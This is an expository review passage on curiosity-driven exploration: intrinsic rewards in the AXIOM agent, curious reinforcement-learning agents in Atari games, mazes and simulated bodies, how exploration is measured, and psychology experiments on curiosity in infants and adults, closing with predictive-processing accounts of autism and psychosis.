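Removing the reward for information gain, by contrast, raised the average score in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences were small. In Cross, the player has to get across an eight-lane road. Without this curiosity reward, the agent hit a few cars in the bottom lanes, stopped trying to cross and scored −7, the best result of any version. With it, the agent kept running into cars and scored −68, but it modelled more of the road, including collisions with different cars in several lanes.

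Merging also changed what AXIOM explored. Once it had combined all the upward moves that did not end in a collision, it expected to learn little from them, so hitting a car of a new colour became more attractive. When the researchers turned merging off, every position had its own component, the agent kept exploring towards the top of the screen, and its score rose from −68 to −34. The researchers leave open when during learning an agent should prune.

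In Explode, where the player catches falling bombs, information gain mattered for only the first few hundred steps, and the number of active components in the recurrent part of the model dropped sharply during training. The design should work this way in a small, stable game, but it also means that growth ends once the existing components explain the game adequately.

The researchers then changed every object's colour halfway through training. AXIOM added new types for some of the recoloured objects and had to relearn how they moved, so its scores often dipped before recovering. In Explode it added one new type for the player and another for the bomb, although neither behaved differently and there was no new cause to represent. Making AXIOM ignore colour removed the problem in Explode, but not in games such as Fruits, where the fruit and the rocks have the same shape.

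### The kinds of part that designers allow

AXIOM can add new types of object but not new properties. The researchers described each object by its position, velocity, colour, size and how long it has been out of sight, and let it interact only with the nearest other object. Suppose that in Gold the dogs chased only players who had collected three coins. AXIOM has no variable for the number of coins collected. If the player turned blue after the third coin, AXIOM could add a type for blue players and learn that dogs chase them. If nothing on the screen changed, AXIOM would model the chasing as random, and neither more components nor more curiosity would help. The researchers acknowledge that they engineered these basic assumptions and hope that later versions will infer them from data.

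Later work in 2026 has a similar limit. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) applies the idea of spare slots to a mechanical system with three operating regimes. An agent with five slots recognised the regimes and performed about as well as one with exactly three. Having too few slots would be worse, because if there were six regimes, at least two would have to share one of the five slots. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) mostly assumes that an engineer specifies the agent's model, and describes choosing the model's structure as current work. It suggests that natural selection has shaped the class of models available to each animal species.

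Within these limits, the models add a new component for data they explain badly. This partly answers the philosophers who ask where an agent's hypotheses come from. AXIOM takes the details of each new component from an observation, so its designers didn't have to list red cars or bouncing balls in advance, but they did decide that hypotheses would be about objects, types and motions.

Curiosity contributes only indirectly to this growth. AXIOM's curiosity reward covers only components it already has, but the reward may lead AXIOM to a place where something unexpected happens, and the surprise then triggers growth. Seeking information about structure is more direct, but the agent in the three-ball puzzle could do so only among rules the researchers had supplied.

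With spare slots for kinds of evening, the household robot could come close to representing a mood. It might assign one slot to evenings when the front door slams and a cup later goes missing, and use the slam to predict the missing cup. It could do this only if someone had included the sound of the door among the features of an evening. If the robot recorded only the weather and the day of the week, it could fill all its slots without finding the pattern.

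## Experiments with curious agents in games and simulated bodies

Unlike AXIOM, whose designers chose in advance the kinds of parts in its model, most curious agents use neural networks that extract features from images or joint positions. Since 2018, researchers have run these agents in video games, mazes and simulated bodies, sometimes for the equivalent of years of play. These experiments show what curiosity rewards do in practice, but give only indirect evidence about how much of its world an agent could predict.

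### Playing without the score

In 2018 Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. The researchers also left out the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can do well at some Atari games just by trying to keep the game going.

The score served only to measure what the agents had learned. Agents with features from an inverse model outscored a randomly acting player in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with features from a fixed random network did so in 70%. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. As more bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict. Running out of lives restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. An agent that seeks prediction errors therefore keeps the ball in play, which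 earns points.

Burda and colleagues suggest that this is common because game designers arrange their games to lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, the result partly reflects how games are designed. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random play. In Pong, matches grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising bounces instead of trying to win. When curious agents played both sides of Pong, their rallies became so long that the emulator started cycling through background colours and the agents' play collapsed.

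In Super Mario Bros., the same kind of agent explored much further when the researchers ran 2,048 copies of the game in parallel instead of 128. It discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. So when an agent stops finding new places, the limit may be its training method rather than its reward.

Some of what the agents learned carried over to new levels. With inverse-model features, practice on level 1-1 helped an agent explore levels 1-2 and 1-3. With random features, it helped on level 1-2, which has the same daytime colours as level 1-1, but not on level 1-3, which is set at night.

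### Televisions, planned and accidental

Burda and colleagues did not see the noisy-TV problem in these games, so they built a maze to demonstrate it. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one furthest from the goal. It could move forwards, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents with only this reward never found the goal. With a curiosity reward added, agents typically learned to reach it every time.

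The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. These agents had a goal reward as well as curiosity, which may have helped them leave the television. The researchers measured how often the agents reached the goal, not how much of the maze they explored.

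*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes experiments in small grid worlds where one action replaced about half of the agent's next observation with random values. This noise greatly reduced the number of states visited by an agent rewarded for prediction error, but barely affected an agent that also estimated how much of its error came from noise. Without the noise, the two explored about equally well.

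Later in 2018, Burda and colleagues saw the same problem in an ordinary game while testing random network distillation. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game with 24 rooms on its first level, deadly obstacles, and rewards that can be hundreds of steps apart. Their version sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, which stops an agent from succeeding by memorising a sequence of moves. This meant that an agent at the edge of a room could not know whether one more step would take it into the next room. The agent rewarded for failing to predict what came next ended up going back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points. The agent with random network distillation averaged 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player.

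### A bonus that fades and one that does not

Both of those agents also received the game's score. When Burda and colleagues withheld the score, agents with random network distillation still consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms, and one found 21. Their scores rose for a while, since an agent has to pick up keys to open doors, but did not stay high. Once picking up keys became repetitive, the agents had no incentive to continue.

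A fading bonus has to lead the agent to the next new place before it disappears. So when the researchers trained on more copies of the game, they controlled how fast the bonus faded by giving the predictor network the same amount of data per update, however many copies they used. Agents trained on more copies then reached higher scores after a similar number of updates.

*Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) describes another weakness of a fading bonus. Once a place is no longer novel, the agent has no reason to return, even if there is more to learn beyond it. The paper's agent therefore combines two measures of novelty. The first compares the current situation with a memory of the current episode (a single playthrough). The agent empties this memory at the start of each episode, so by this measure a room it has visited thousands of times counts as new again. The second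 is the error from random network distillation, which can multiply the reward by up to five. This factor falls to one as the agent becomes familiar with the game, but the agent still gets a reward for touring the rooms in each episode.

Badia and colleagues tested the agent without any task reward in mazes of 21 × 21 squares. At every step each piece of wall randomly took one of five colours, so the agent almost never saw the same image twice. The agent learned features from an inverse model, and these features ignored the colours. It explored each maze by following one branch to its end before backing out to try another. An agent with random features and one with only random network distillation learned to avoid the walls, because hitting a wall ended the episode, but they did not explore branch by branch. An agent could collect novelty just by moving between two squares while the walls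 changed colour.

In the Atari game Pitfall!, the agent visited an average of 46 rooms per episode and crossed 14 rooms before it found its first reward. It averaged 8,400 points, whereas earlier agents had scored nothing there without human demonstrations or hand-made features. It beat the human benchmark in 51 of 57 Atari games. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021), a later agent, Agent57, beat the benchmark in all 57. The survey also describes Go-Explore, which first finds a solution to a hard game and then trains an agent to imitate it under randomised conditions, so that the agent can cope with variation.

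The reward in Never Give Up keeps the agent from stopping, but it does not ensure that the agent keeps learning, because a tour of the same 46 rooms produces reward in every episode, even if the agent discovers nothing new.

### Learning a model before knowing the task

The Atari and maze agents learned policies, and researchers judged them by how they played. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) tested whether curiosity produces a useful world model. Their agent, Plan2Explore, simulates sequences of actions in its model and prefers those where five small networks disagree about what comes next. It can compute this disagreement, which is its reward, before acting, so it can head for places where it expects to learn.

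The researchers used the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies with tasks such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged walker run, each scored out of 1,000. The agent saw only small camera images and explored for 3.5 million steps without a task. The researchers then supplied a reward function, and the agent learned the task inside its model, without any new experience of the simulator. Researchers call this a zero-shot test. For comparison, they trained the Dreamer agent with the task reward from the beginning and built another model from random actions.

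| Score after 3.5 million steps | Plan2Explore | Random actions | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 tasks | 564 | 342 | 695 |
| Cheetah running | 784 | 1 | 889 |
| One-legged hopper hopping | 433 | 12 | 337 |
| Finger turning an object (hard version) | 271 | 464 | 436 |
| Four-legged robot walking | 183 | 130 | 921 |

On average, Plan2Explore reached 81% of the score of the agent that had known the task. Curiosity made the largest difference for the cheetah and the hopper, where random movements produce almost nothing worth learning from. In four of the 20 tasks, the model built from random actions scored higher.

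In a second experiment, an agent that collected data while learning to run forwards could not run backwards or do flips. It did about as well on those tasks as it would have with data from random movement, and Plan2Explore did better on all of them. Training on one task had narrowed the first agent's experience, so its model did not cover the other ways the cheetah's body could move.

### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

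Researchers had tested curiosity and related rewards in different agents and environments, which made the results hard to compare. In 2026 Keller and colleagues tested 24 of these rewards in the same Dreamer agent. Nine reward curiosity, using signals such as prediction error, disagreement and learning progress. Four reward the agent for spreading its visits widely, and eleven reward competence, meaning control over what happens or behaviours that an observer can tell apart. They also compared three ways of training the world model's features: reconstructing each observation, predicting the encoding of the next observation, and matching the features to the encoding of the current one.

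The agents received joint readings instead of images on all 25 control tasks and explored for 1 million steps. In a zero-shot test, agents trained with many of the exploration rewards matched an agent trained on the task. The best results came from disagreement, the reward from Never Give Up, and a more elaborate estimate of information gain. The average across tasks was an interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, so it could hide tasks on which an agent failed.

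The agents did much worse in Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools. Some achievements, such as waking up, can be earned on their own, while others, such as making a stone pickaxe, depend on earlier ones. After 5 million steps of exploration from images, the agent with the best reward reached 51% of the supervised agent's score. Many of the rewards for spreading visits across states or gaining control did no better than random actions.

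Keller and colleagues think the game itself caused the difference, because curiosity also did well on simulated bodies when the agent saw only images. In a physics simulation the same laws apply to every movement, so a model can generalise from what the agent has tried. In Craftax, an agent that has never made a stone pickaxe has no experience of what it can do with one.

#### Moving to a new task

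In the transfer test, agents explored by controlling a two-legged walker in an environment set up for standing. The researchers then used each agent's model to train policies for standing, walking and running. When the agents observed joint readings, the best policies matched or nearly matched agents trained directly on each task. When they observed images, the rewards for control did much worse, while the rewards for curiosity and for visiting a wide range of states still did well.

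A harder test used a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, where the agents explored for 1 million steps. Keller and colleagues show results for moving a kettle, flipping a light switch and sliding open a cabinet, and they mention three other tasks briefly. Random network distillation led to 100% success with the microwave. None of the 24 rewards led to success with a hinged cabinet, and only one led to any success with a stove burner, at 20%. The researchers therefore say that the results they show do not establish that the agents covered all the tasks. The kitchen was a single fixed workspace, and every agent failed to learn part of it.

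For the adaptation test, the researchers kept each agent's world model and stored experience but replaced the parts that choose actions for the task. After 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax, the agent that had explored with the Never Give Up reward scored 15.8. An agent starting from scratch scored 5.9 after the same practice and needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. These figures exclude the 5 million steps of exploration, so starting from scratch would have been quicker if the agent needed to learn only this one task. If the same model saved as much practice on a second task, exploring first would take fewer steps overall, 6 million instead of about 6.2 million.

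On the walker, longer practice inside the model improved both zero-shot performance and later adaptation. In Craftax, it improved zero-shot performance up to 50,000 updates, but the agents then learned less from real experience, and at 500,000 updates they adapted significantly worse. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model simulated familiar situations accurately but not the ones needed for further progress, so additional practice committed the policy to what the model already covered. If so, an agent's behavior can narrow even though its model has lost nothing.

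#### Why plain prediction error did well

The simplest curiosity reward, the error in predicting the world model's next features, did especially well in the Craftax zero-shot test. Keller and colleagues also compared simple rewards with more complex ones across nine adaptation settings. The gains over starting from scratch are in percentage points of the supervised agent's score.

| Simple reward | Gain | More elaborate reward | Gain |
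|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in the world model's own features | 17.7 | Prediction error in inverse-model features | 12.8 |
| Disagreement between networks | 19.8 | Two more complex estimates of information gain | 18.0 and 10.7 |
| Random network distillation | 20.1 | Never Give Up | 23.8 |
| Distance from earlier states | −1.7 | Distance from earlier states, with learned prototypes | 25.8 |

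The researchers' explanation is that a good world model already supplies suitable features. Dreamer trains its features to preserve what the agent observes while keeping them predictable, so they may leave out some of the noise that inverse models filter out. A curiosity reward that learns its own features would then repeat that work. This is plausible, but the comparison did not isolate the effect, because the rewards also differ in their settings. The comparison also included no environments with a television, which are where prediction error does worst.

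Never Give Up was the most successful reward in Craftax. Keller and colleagues attribute this to its two memories, one for the current episode and one for the agent's whole life, which suit a game with long chains of achievements. But their version had a much shorter memory than the original. The agent learned its exploration policy from imagined 15-step sequences, and the reward compared each imagined state only with earlier ones in the same sequence. The reward could not have recorded places the agent had reached hundreds of steps before, so its benefit may have come from something else, such as encouraging varied behaviour over a short stretch.

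### When the agent's features change

In a Dreamer agent, exploration determines what the network trains on, and the trained network determines what looks new. Mantiuk and colleagues studied this loop by giving similar rewards to two agents. One had a fixed table of states, each recording the agent's position and the direction it faced. The other, a Dreamer agent, learned its own description of the world from images. Both explored a small grid world with walls, deadly lava and slippery ice, starting in a corner with a narrow exit.

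With the table, a count-based reward for rare states did reward the agent for reaching rare states. In the Dreamer agent, the network kept revising its codes for the same places, and the reward counted each new code as a new state. Suppose an agent has spent 1,000 of its 10,000 steps in one corner, so that the reward for being there is −ln(1,000/10,000), or 2.3. If the network then assigns the corner a new code, the reward jumps to −ln(1/10,000), or 9.2, although nothing in the corner has changed. Of the rewards tested on Dreamer, this one produced the least varied observations and actions. The agent could keep getting high rewards by going back and forth between a few places, because the network kept changing their codes as it learned.

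A learned representation also changed how an agent behaved when rewarded for empowerment. The table agent stayed where it started, while the Dreamer agent explored its whole corner room but never got through the narrow exit. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers could not calculate empowerment the same way for both agents.

Dreamer agents then trained in four simpler worlds, which were either predictable or random and either harmful or harmless, and were tested on new layouts with a task reward. Exploring for novelty or information gain worked best in predictable worlds, and exploring for empowerment worked best in random ones. In a predictable world, the empowerment agent settled in an open area away from walls and lava, where it could move freely. When obstacles moved at random, it had to keep moving to preserve its options, so it covered more ground. Combining information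 gain and empowerment generally worked as well as either alone, or better.

The table agent had already shown why such a combination might help. It discovered the most states when rewarded for information gain alone, but it also died often because it was drawn to the ice. Adding empowerment to the reward increased its discoveries per death.

### What the measures capture

These experiments measure exploration in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which agent seems to have learned more. Suppose two household robots explore a ten-room house. One stays in three rooms and learns to predict the results of its actions with 99% accuracy there but only 20% elsewhere. The other spends equal time in all ten rooms and reaches 70% in each.

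| Measure | Robot that stays in three rooms | Robot that visits all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms visited | 3 | 10 |
| Accuracy on its own experience | 99% | 70% |
| Accuracy averaged over the whole house | 44% | 70% |
| Rooms predicted with at least 90% accuracy | 3 | 0 |
| Rooms predicted with at least 60% accuracy | 3 | 10 |

The last two rows measure coverage, and which model is better depends on what counts as predicting well. A robot would do better with the first model if it had to fetch a cup from one of the three familiar rooms, but with the second if it had to fetch a box from the attic.

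The simplest way to measure exploration is to count the places an agent visits, and researchers have counted rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, squares in a maze and states in a grid world. They can calculate the share visited only if they know the total, which is easy when a level has 24 rooms and much harder in an open world. Variety in what the agent sees is a poor substitute for counting places. In Mantiuk and colleagues' world with randomly moving walls, the information-gain agent saw highly varied images because it kept watching the walls, but it stayed near its starting point and reached the goal least often.

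Performance on later tasks shows whether the agent learned something it can use. Keller and colleagues chose this measure because they think experience is valuable if it builds a model that can predict the results of actions and guide behaviour. Such a test covers only what its tasks require. Standing, walking and running use the same body on the same ground, so a model could support all three without predicting anything else. The kitchen results would also have looked better if the researchers had tested only the microwave.

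Prediction accuracy comes closest to measuring the world model itself, and Keller and colleagues note that a 2020 project on learning progress judged curiosity by the predictive model it produced. Choosing what to test is difficult because an agent's own recent experience is a biased sample. A curious agent goes where its predictions are poor, while a cautious one stays where they are good. A fair comparison needs situations that neither agent chose, including untried actions.

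None of these measures shows whether a model has gained a new variable. A network's features can come to distinguish situations they used to represent the same way, but a rising score or room count does not show which distinctions are new. To find out, a researcher would have to check the features before and after exploration for a particular variable, such as whether the agent is carrying a key.

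### Small worlds and fixed budgets

The experiments also ended after a set amount of training. The longest Atari runs amount to many years of play at the original speed of 60 frames per second, while the world-model experiments were much shorter.

| Experiment | Length of run | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Burda and colleagues, Montezuma's Revenge without the score | 2 billion frames (about 1 year) | Rooms found, score |
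| Burda and colleagues, largest run with the score | 16 billion frames (8.5 years) | Score |
| Badia and colleagues, Atari | 35 billion frames (over 18 years) | Score, rooms per episode in one game |
| Sekar and colleagues, simulated bodies | 3.5 million steps | Later task scores |
| Keller and colleagues, simulated bodies | 1 million steps | Later task scores |
| Keller and colleagues, Craftax | 5 million steps | Later task scores |
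| Mantiuk and colleagues, Dreamer in grid worlds | 1 million steps | States found, deaths, later task scores |

A cumulative total, such as the number of rooms found, must eventually level off in a closed world. A plateau could mean that the agent has found everything, that its reward has faded, or that it lacks the skill to go further. Sekar and colleagues expect their agent's reward to vanish once it has explored the whole environment, which would be a success in a small simulated world.

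The runs on Montezuma's Revenge come closest to showing where exploration levels off. With the game score included in the reward, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. A smaller set of agents trained longer, for up to 1.6 billion frames, and averaged 7,570 points. One of them visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once, so longer training did uncover more, although rarely. Burda and colleagues noticed that once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began playing with danger, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that dangerous moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The agent kept earning a curiosity reward this way without finding new rooms.

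The level still had a final room to explore, behind two locked doors. There are four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once. To reach the last room, the agent must leave two of the easier doors shut, although opening them would bring an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that the curiosity bonus was too small to make up for that lost reward, so agents only rarely came upon the right strategy. More frames gave them more chances to stumble on it, but the bonus gave them no reason to save a key for a room they had never seen.

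## Experiments on curiosity and attention in people

Psychologists record how long infants look at something, which activities adults choose, and how much work people will do for an answer, and from this they infer what human curiosity responds to. The candidates include most of the signals that engineers use as intrinsic rewards: surprise, novelty, information gain and learning progress.

### Too simple and too complex

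Infants look away when they lose interest. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven to eight months a series of animations in which a patterned screen rose and fell, sometimes revealing a toy, such as a fire engine, and sometimes nothing. The chance of seeing the toy ranged from 0 to 100% across animations, and each animation ran until the infant looked away for more than a second.

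The researchers estimated how surprising each event would be to a learner that counts outcomes and starts as if it had seen each one once. After four reveals that all showed the toy, this learner gives the toy a probability of 5/6. Seeing the toy again then has a surprise of 0.26 bits, and finding nothing has a surprise of 2.58 bits. Infants tended to look away at very predictable or very surprising events. They were most likely to keep watching at about 1.25 bits, the surprise of an event with a 42% chance.

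An increase of one standard deviation in the squared measure of surprise, which is high when surprise is either very low or very high, raised the rate of looking away by only 5%. In a second experiment, where 30 infants watched objects pop up from three boxes, the same increase raised the rate by 31%.

A preference for medium surprise would explain why infants lose interest in a toy that always appears, since each reappearance surprises them less. But it wouldn't make them lose interest in a toy that appears at random half the time, because each reveal would still carry about 1 bit of surprise however long they watched, which is close to the level they prefer.

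The preferred level of complexity may also change with age. *Edge structure influences infants’ and toddlers’ engagement with natural scenes* (2026) cites earlier work in which older infants preferred more complex patterns than younger ones. In its own tests, the number of edges in a picture affected how long older infants looked at it, but not how long younger infants or toddlers did.

### Infants who follow what they learn

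In *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, Poli, Serino and colleagues tried to separate surprise from learning in eight-month-olds. A shape appeared in the middle of a screen, vanished, and came back in one of four quadrants. Depending on the sequence, it returned to the same quadrant 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. Each sequence had up to 15 trials and stopped when the infant looked away for more than a second.

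The researchers measured information gain by how much each reappearance changed the probabilities an ideal learner would give the four quadrants. Before the first trial, each quadrant has a probability of 25%. If the shape then appears at the top left, that quadrant might rise to 40% and the others fall to 20%. A learner that counts this way would get the following values.

| Event | Surprise (nats) | Information gain (nats) |
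|---|---|---|
| First appearance, top left | 1.39 | 0.054 |
| Eighth appearance in a row at the top left | 0.32 | 0.001 |
| Another quadrant after seven at the top left | 2.40 | 0.029 |

When a shape appears in one quadrant and later moves to another, the move is the most surprising event, but the first appearance teaches the learner more. In *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025), information gain was the best predictor of infants' looking. They looked longer when there was more to learn and tended to look away when nothing was left. Surprise and predictability also mattered, but less.

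De Boer and colleagues then followed up 60 children who had done this task as infants. Those whose looking had followed information gain more closely tended to have higher IQ scores at three and a half, and the team suggests that curiosity may give especially curious infants a boost. The link is a correlation, so something else could have raised both. The researchers also departed from their registered plan in three ways, including the measure of looking, although they say they chose the new measure before the analysis began. The sample was narrow, since at least one parent had higher education in 93% of families.

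Older children and adults behave similarly when they can choose. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. They could switch characters whenever they liked, and they preferred ones that were newer to them and offered more learning progress. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022) reports that adults stayed with an activity while their prediction errors were shrinking quickly and became more likely to leave as the improvement slowed. When they left, novelty and expected progress guided their choice of the next activity.

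*No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants' Novel Word Learning* (2025) compared infants who followed their curiosity in choosing what to learn about with infants who saw a matched or a random sequence. The researchers expected the first group to learn the names of new objects better, but found no evidence that it did.

### A ball that rolls through a wall

Surprise can also make infants investigate. In 2015, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds objects that seemed to break a physical rule, for example by passing through a solid wall, floating without support, or vanishing behind one screen and reappearing from behind another. According to *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events*, these infants then explored the object more than infants who had seen an ordinary event, and were more likely to learn a new property of it.

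The time infants spend looking at such events is weaker evidence, because an impossible event also looks different from a possible one. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* notes that developmental psychologists still disagree about whether visual differences alone could explain longer looking. Those differences less easily explain why infants who see a ball roll through a wall then bang the ball, as though testing whether it is solid.

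These results seem to conflict with those of Kidd and colleagues, whose infants looked away from very surprising events. This may be because an empty space where a toy usually sits gives an infant little to investigate, whereas an infant handed a ball that passed through a wall can test it. *Exploring individual differences in infants’ looking preferences for impossible events* reports that some infants are much more interested in impossible events than others.

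The infants' banging of the ball is the closest these experiments come to model expansion. An infant that expects every object to be solid needs a new hypothesis to explain the ball, and its exploration looks like a search for one. But the infant might equally be using a distinction it already had between solid things and things that aren't, such as water. The exploration and the later learning are consistent with both explanations.

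### Four families of monsters

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest test of whether adults monitor learning progress. The data come from 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which decided the food. In the next, they differed in two features but only one mattered. In the hardest learnable family, both mattered. In the last family, the food was random and could not be predicted.

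Everyone practised each family 15 times and then made 250 free choices. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They told the other 186 only that they could choose what they liked.

| Share of free choices | Told to learn | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Two features, one matters | 19.3% | 21.4% |
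| Two features, both matter | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The players who wanted to learn spent the most time on the random monsters, which had no pattern to learn. They could not know this at first, because a family they kept getting wrong seemed to be the one that needed the most study. The random monsters attracted them much as a noisy television attracts an agent that seeks out prediction error.

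Ten and colleagues then tested which signals best explained each person's choices. Their model scored each family by the player's recent accuracy and by learning progress, the change in accuracy between the earlier and later parts of the last 15 guesses. This model fitted better than models based on accuracy alone, progress alone or random choice, and it was the best of the four for 71% of the players told to learn and 74% of the others.

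The size of the effect calls for more caution. The average weight on progress, on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other. The standard deviation was about 0.64, so progress attracted some players and put off many others. Progress is also hard to measure over so few guesses. If someone guesses blindly at the random family, the difference in accuracy between seven earlier and eight later guesses has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, and a player could easily mistake such a chance difference for progress.

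Some players chose monster families mainly by their progress and others mainly by their error rate. Of those who followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who preferred families they got wrong. After about 80 choices, the players who followed their error rate drifted towards the random monsters. This fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that following progress caused the better learning, because people who learn quickly also have more progress to follow.

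### What people leave behind

If people stay with an activity while they are improving and leave when improvement slows, they will spread their attention over more activities without anyone telling them what to learn. A player who masters one family has a reason to try the next, and a child who knows where one character hides has a reason to pick another. Nearly two thirds of the players who were free to choose mastered at least two families.

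A learner who follows the same rule abandons topics that are slow to start. Someone who hasn't yet thought of combining two features may improve no faster at the hardest learnable family than at the random one. Only 52 of the 186 players who were free to choose and 88 of the 196 told to learn mastered all three learnable families. Ten and colleagues found that the first group fell short because they tended to stay with easy families, and the second because they tended to take on too much difficulty. *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search* (2014) describes both tendencies in the same people, who moved gradually from easy games to harder ones but also tried the hardest, which were far beyond their skill.

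Someone who leaves a topic may return to it after learning something else that makes it easier, just as older infants can cope with patterns that younger ones avoid. These experiments last an hour or less, so they don't show how often people go back.

### Fifty random pictures

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that people also stay with randomness when they have stopped learning from it. Participants navigated a network of 61 pictures by clicking one of three discs under each picture. Six pictures formed a path to a goal. At the fourth, one disc led into a set of 50 pictures. Within that set, two of the three discs jumped to another of the 50 at random, and the third led back to the path.

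Each participant had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but they didn't know that the network was designed so that they would almost certainly reach the same one every time. Some participants found the 2-franc goal and had good reason to look for a better one, while others had already found the best.

The 57 people in the analysis learned to avoid dead ends but kept going back to the random pictures. Those who had found only 2 francs searched as long before their fifth goal as before their second. Even some of those who had found 4 francs kept visiting the random pictures, although there was no larger reward to find. Confusion is unlikely to explain the return visits, because 30 of the 57 later drew the whole path correctly from memory.

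The researchers fitted four learning models to the clicks. A model that rewarded novelty, meaning pictures that had come up rarely, explained most participants' choices better than one that rewarded information gain, one that rewarded surprise, or one with no intrinsic reward. The random part stays novel because it divides its visits among 50 pictures, so each one remains rarer than the pictures on the path, even after a person has understood how the discs work. Information gain would have faded by then.

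The winning model has about 30 adjustable numbers, and Modirshanechi and colleagues say it summarises behaviour and may not match what goes on in people's minds. It correctly predicted somewhat more than 40% of clicks in the first search and more than 60% in the last, compared with 33% by chance. The researchers compare the behaviour to endless scrolling on social media, where the next video is always new.

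This is compatible with the evidence that people leave when learning slows, because the tasks differ. The monster game had nothing hidden in it, whereas people searching for a better goal had reason to look wherever they had looked least. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021) reports a similar result in a network without the random part, and suggests that people asked to draw the most accurate map might seek uncertainty instead. So human curiosity probably follows more than one quantity, and the one that dominates seems to depend on the person's goal.

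### Trusting errors too much in autism

There is also good evidence that healthy people weight information by its precision. Lao-Rodríguez, Cacciato-Salcedo and Malmierca (2026), in *The predictive processing embodied in brain conditions*, cite an experiment in which people judged objects by sight and touch together. They gave more weight to whichever sense was more reliable, and their combined estimates varied less than estimates from either sense alone. People also learn faster in settings that change often than in stable ones.

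Some researchers think this adjustment works differently in autism. They propose that the brain gives small sensory errors unusually high precision and doesn't lower it when the errors are only noise. Every slight change then seems to matter, which could explain why sounds or textures can be overwhelming and why some autistic people prefer fixed routines.

Suppose a bus arrives at times that vary around the timetable with a standard deviation of five minutes. If a passenger moves their expected arrival time 10% of the way towards each new arrival time, it will wobble by about 1.1 minutes. If they move it 60% of the way, it will wobble by about 3.3 minutes. But if the timetable shifts by 20 minutes, the faster rate closes 84% of the gap after two buses and the slower rate only 19%. Most people use something like the slower rate when the service is stable and the faster one when it keeps changing.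 A person whose precision was high and inflexible would learn at nearly the same fast rate in both cases.

The tests support part of this account. Lao-Rodríguez and colleagues report modelling work in which autistic people had no general difficulty predicting events but adjusted their learning rates less to how changeable the setting was. Alotaibi (2026), in *Predictive coding in psychopathology*, adds that recordings of the brain's magnetic fields show less beta-band activity during prediction tasks, which researchers often interpret as a sign that expectations have less influence. Researchers have not settled whether autistic expectations are weak, so that they have little effect on perception, or inflexible, so that they are slow to change. Either would make behaviour look rigid.

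Some evidence also goes against the idea that high precision narrows exploration. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (2024) links autistic traits to more effective exploration in a learning game. Someone who takes small errors seriously may keep working at a problem after others have moved on.

### Misplaced salience in psychosis

Accounts of psychosis also use prediction errors and precision. In one version, the brain gives too much precision to errors that are only noise, so an ordinary glance or sound seems meaningful. In this view, a delusion is the person's attempt to explain why so many things seem significant. The person infers causes that aren't there, as the household robot did when it trusted a single night of footsteps too much.

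In another version, expectations are too strong, so a person who expects a voice hears one. The usual evidence comes from mismatch negativity, an electrical response in the brain to an odd sound in a regular series. Many studies find that it is weaker in psychosis, which researchers take as a sign of weaker error signals. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors count for too much, though a brain that treats all errors as important might distinguish the odd sound less sharply. Alotaibi considers the direction of the disturbance an open question, since some models begin with over-precise sensory errors and others with weak or unreliable high-level expectations.

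### Explaining or redescribing

In a paper published in January 2026, Alotaibi asks whether accounts like these explain psychiatric conditions or only describe them in a shared vocabulary. The worry is that a theorist can find an explanation to fit almost any symptom afterwards, because errors and expectations can each be too precise or not precise enough, at low or high levels of the brain's hierarchy. Comparing possible disturbances, Alotaibi links schizophrenia to over-precise beliefs and the wider psychosis spectrum to overweighted errors.

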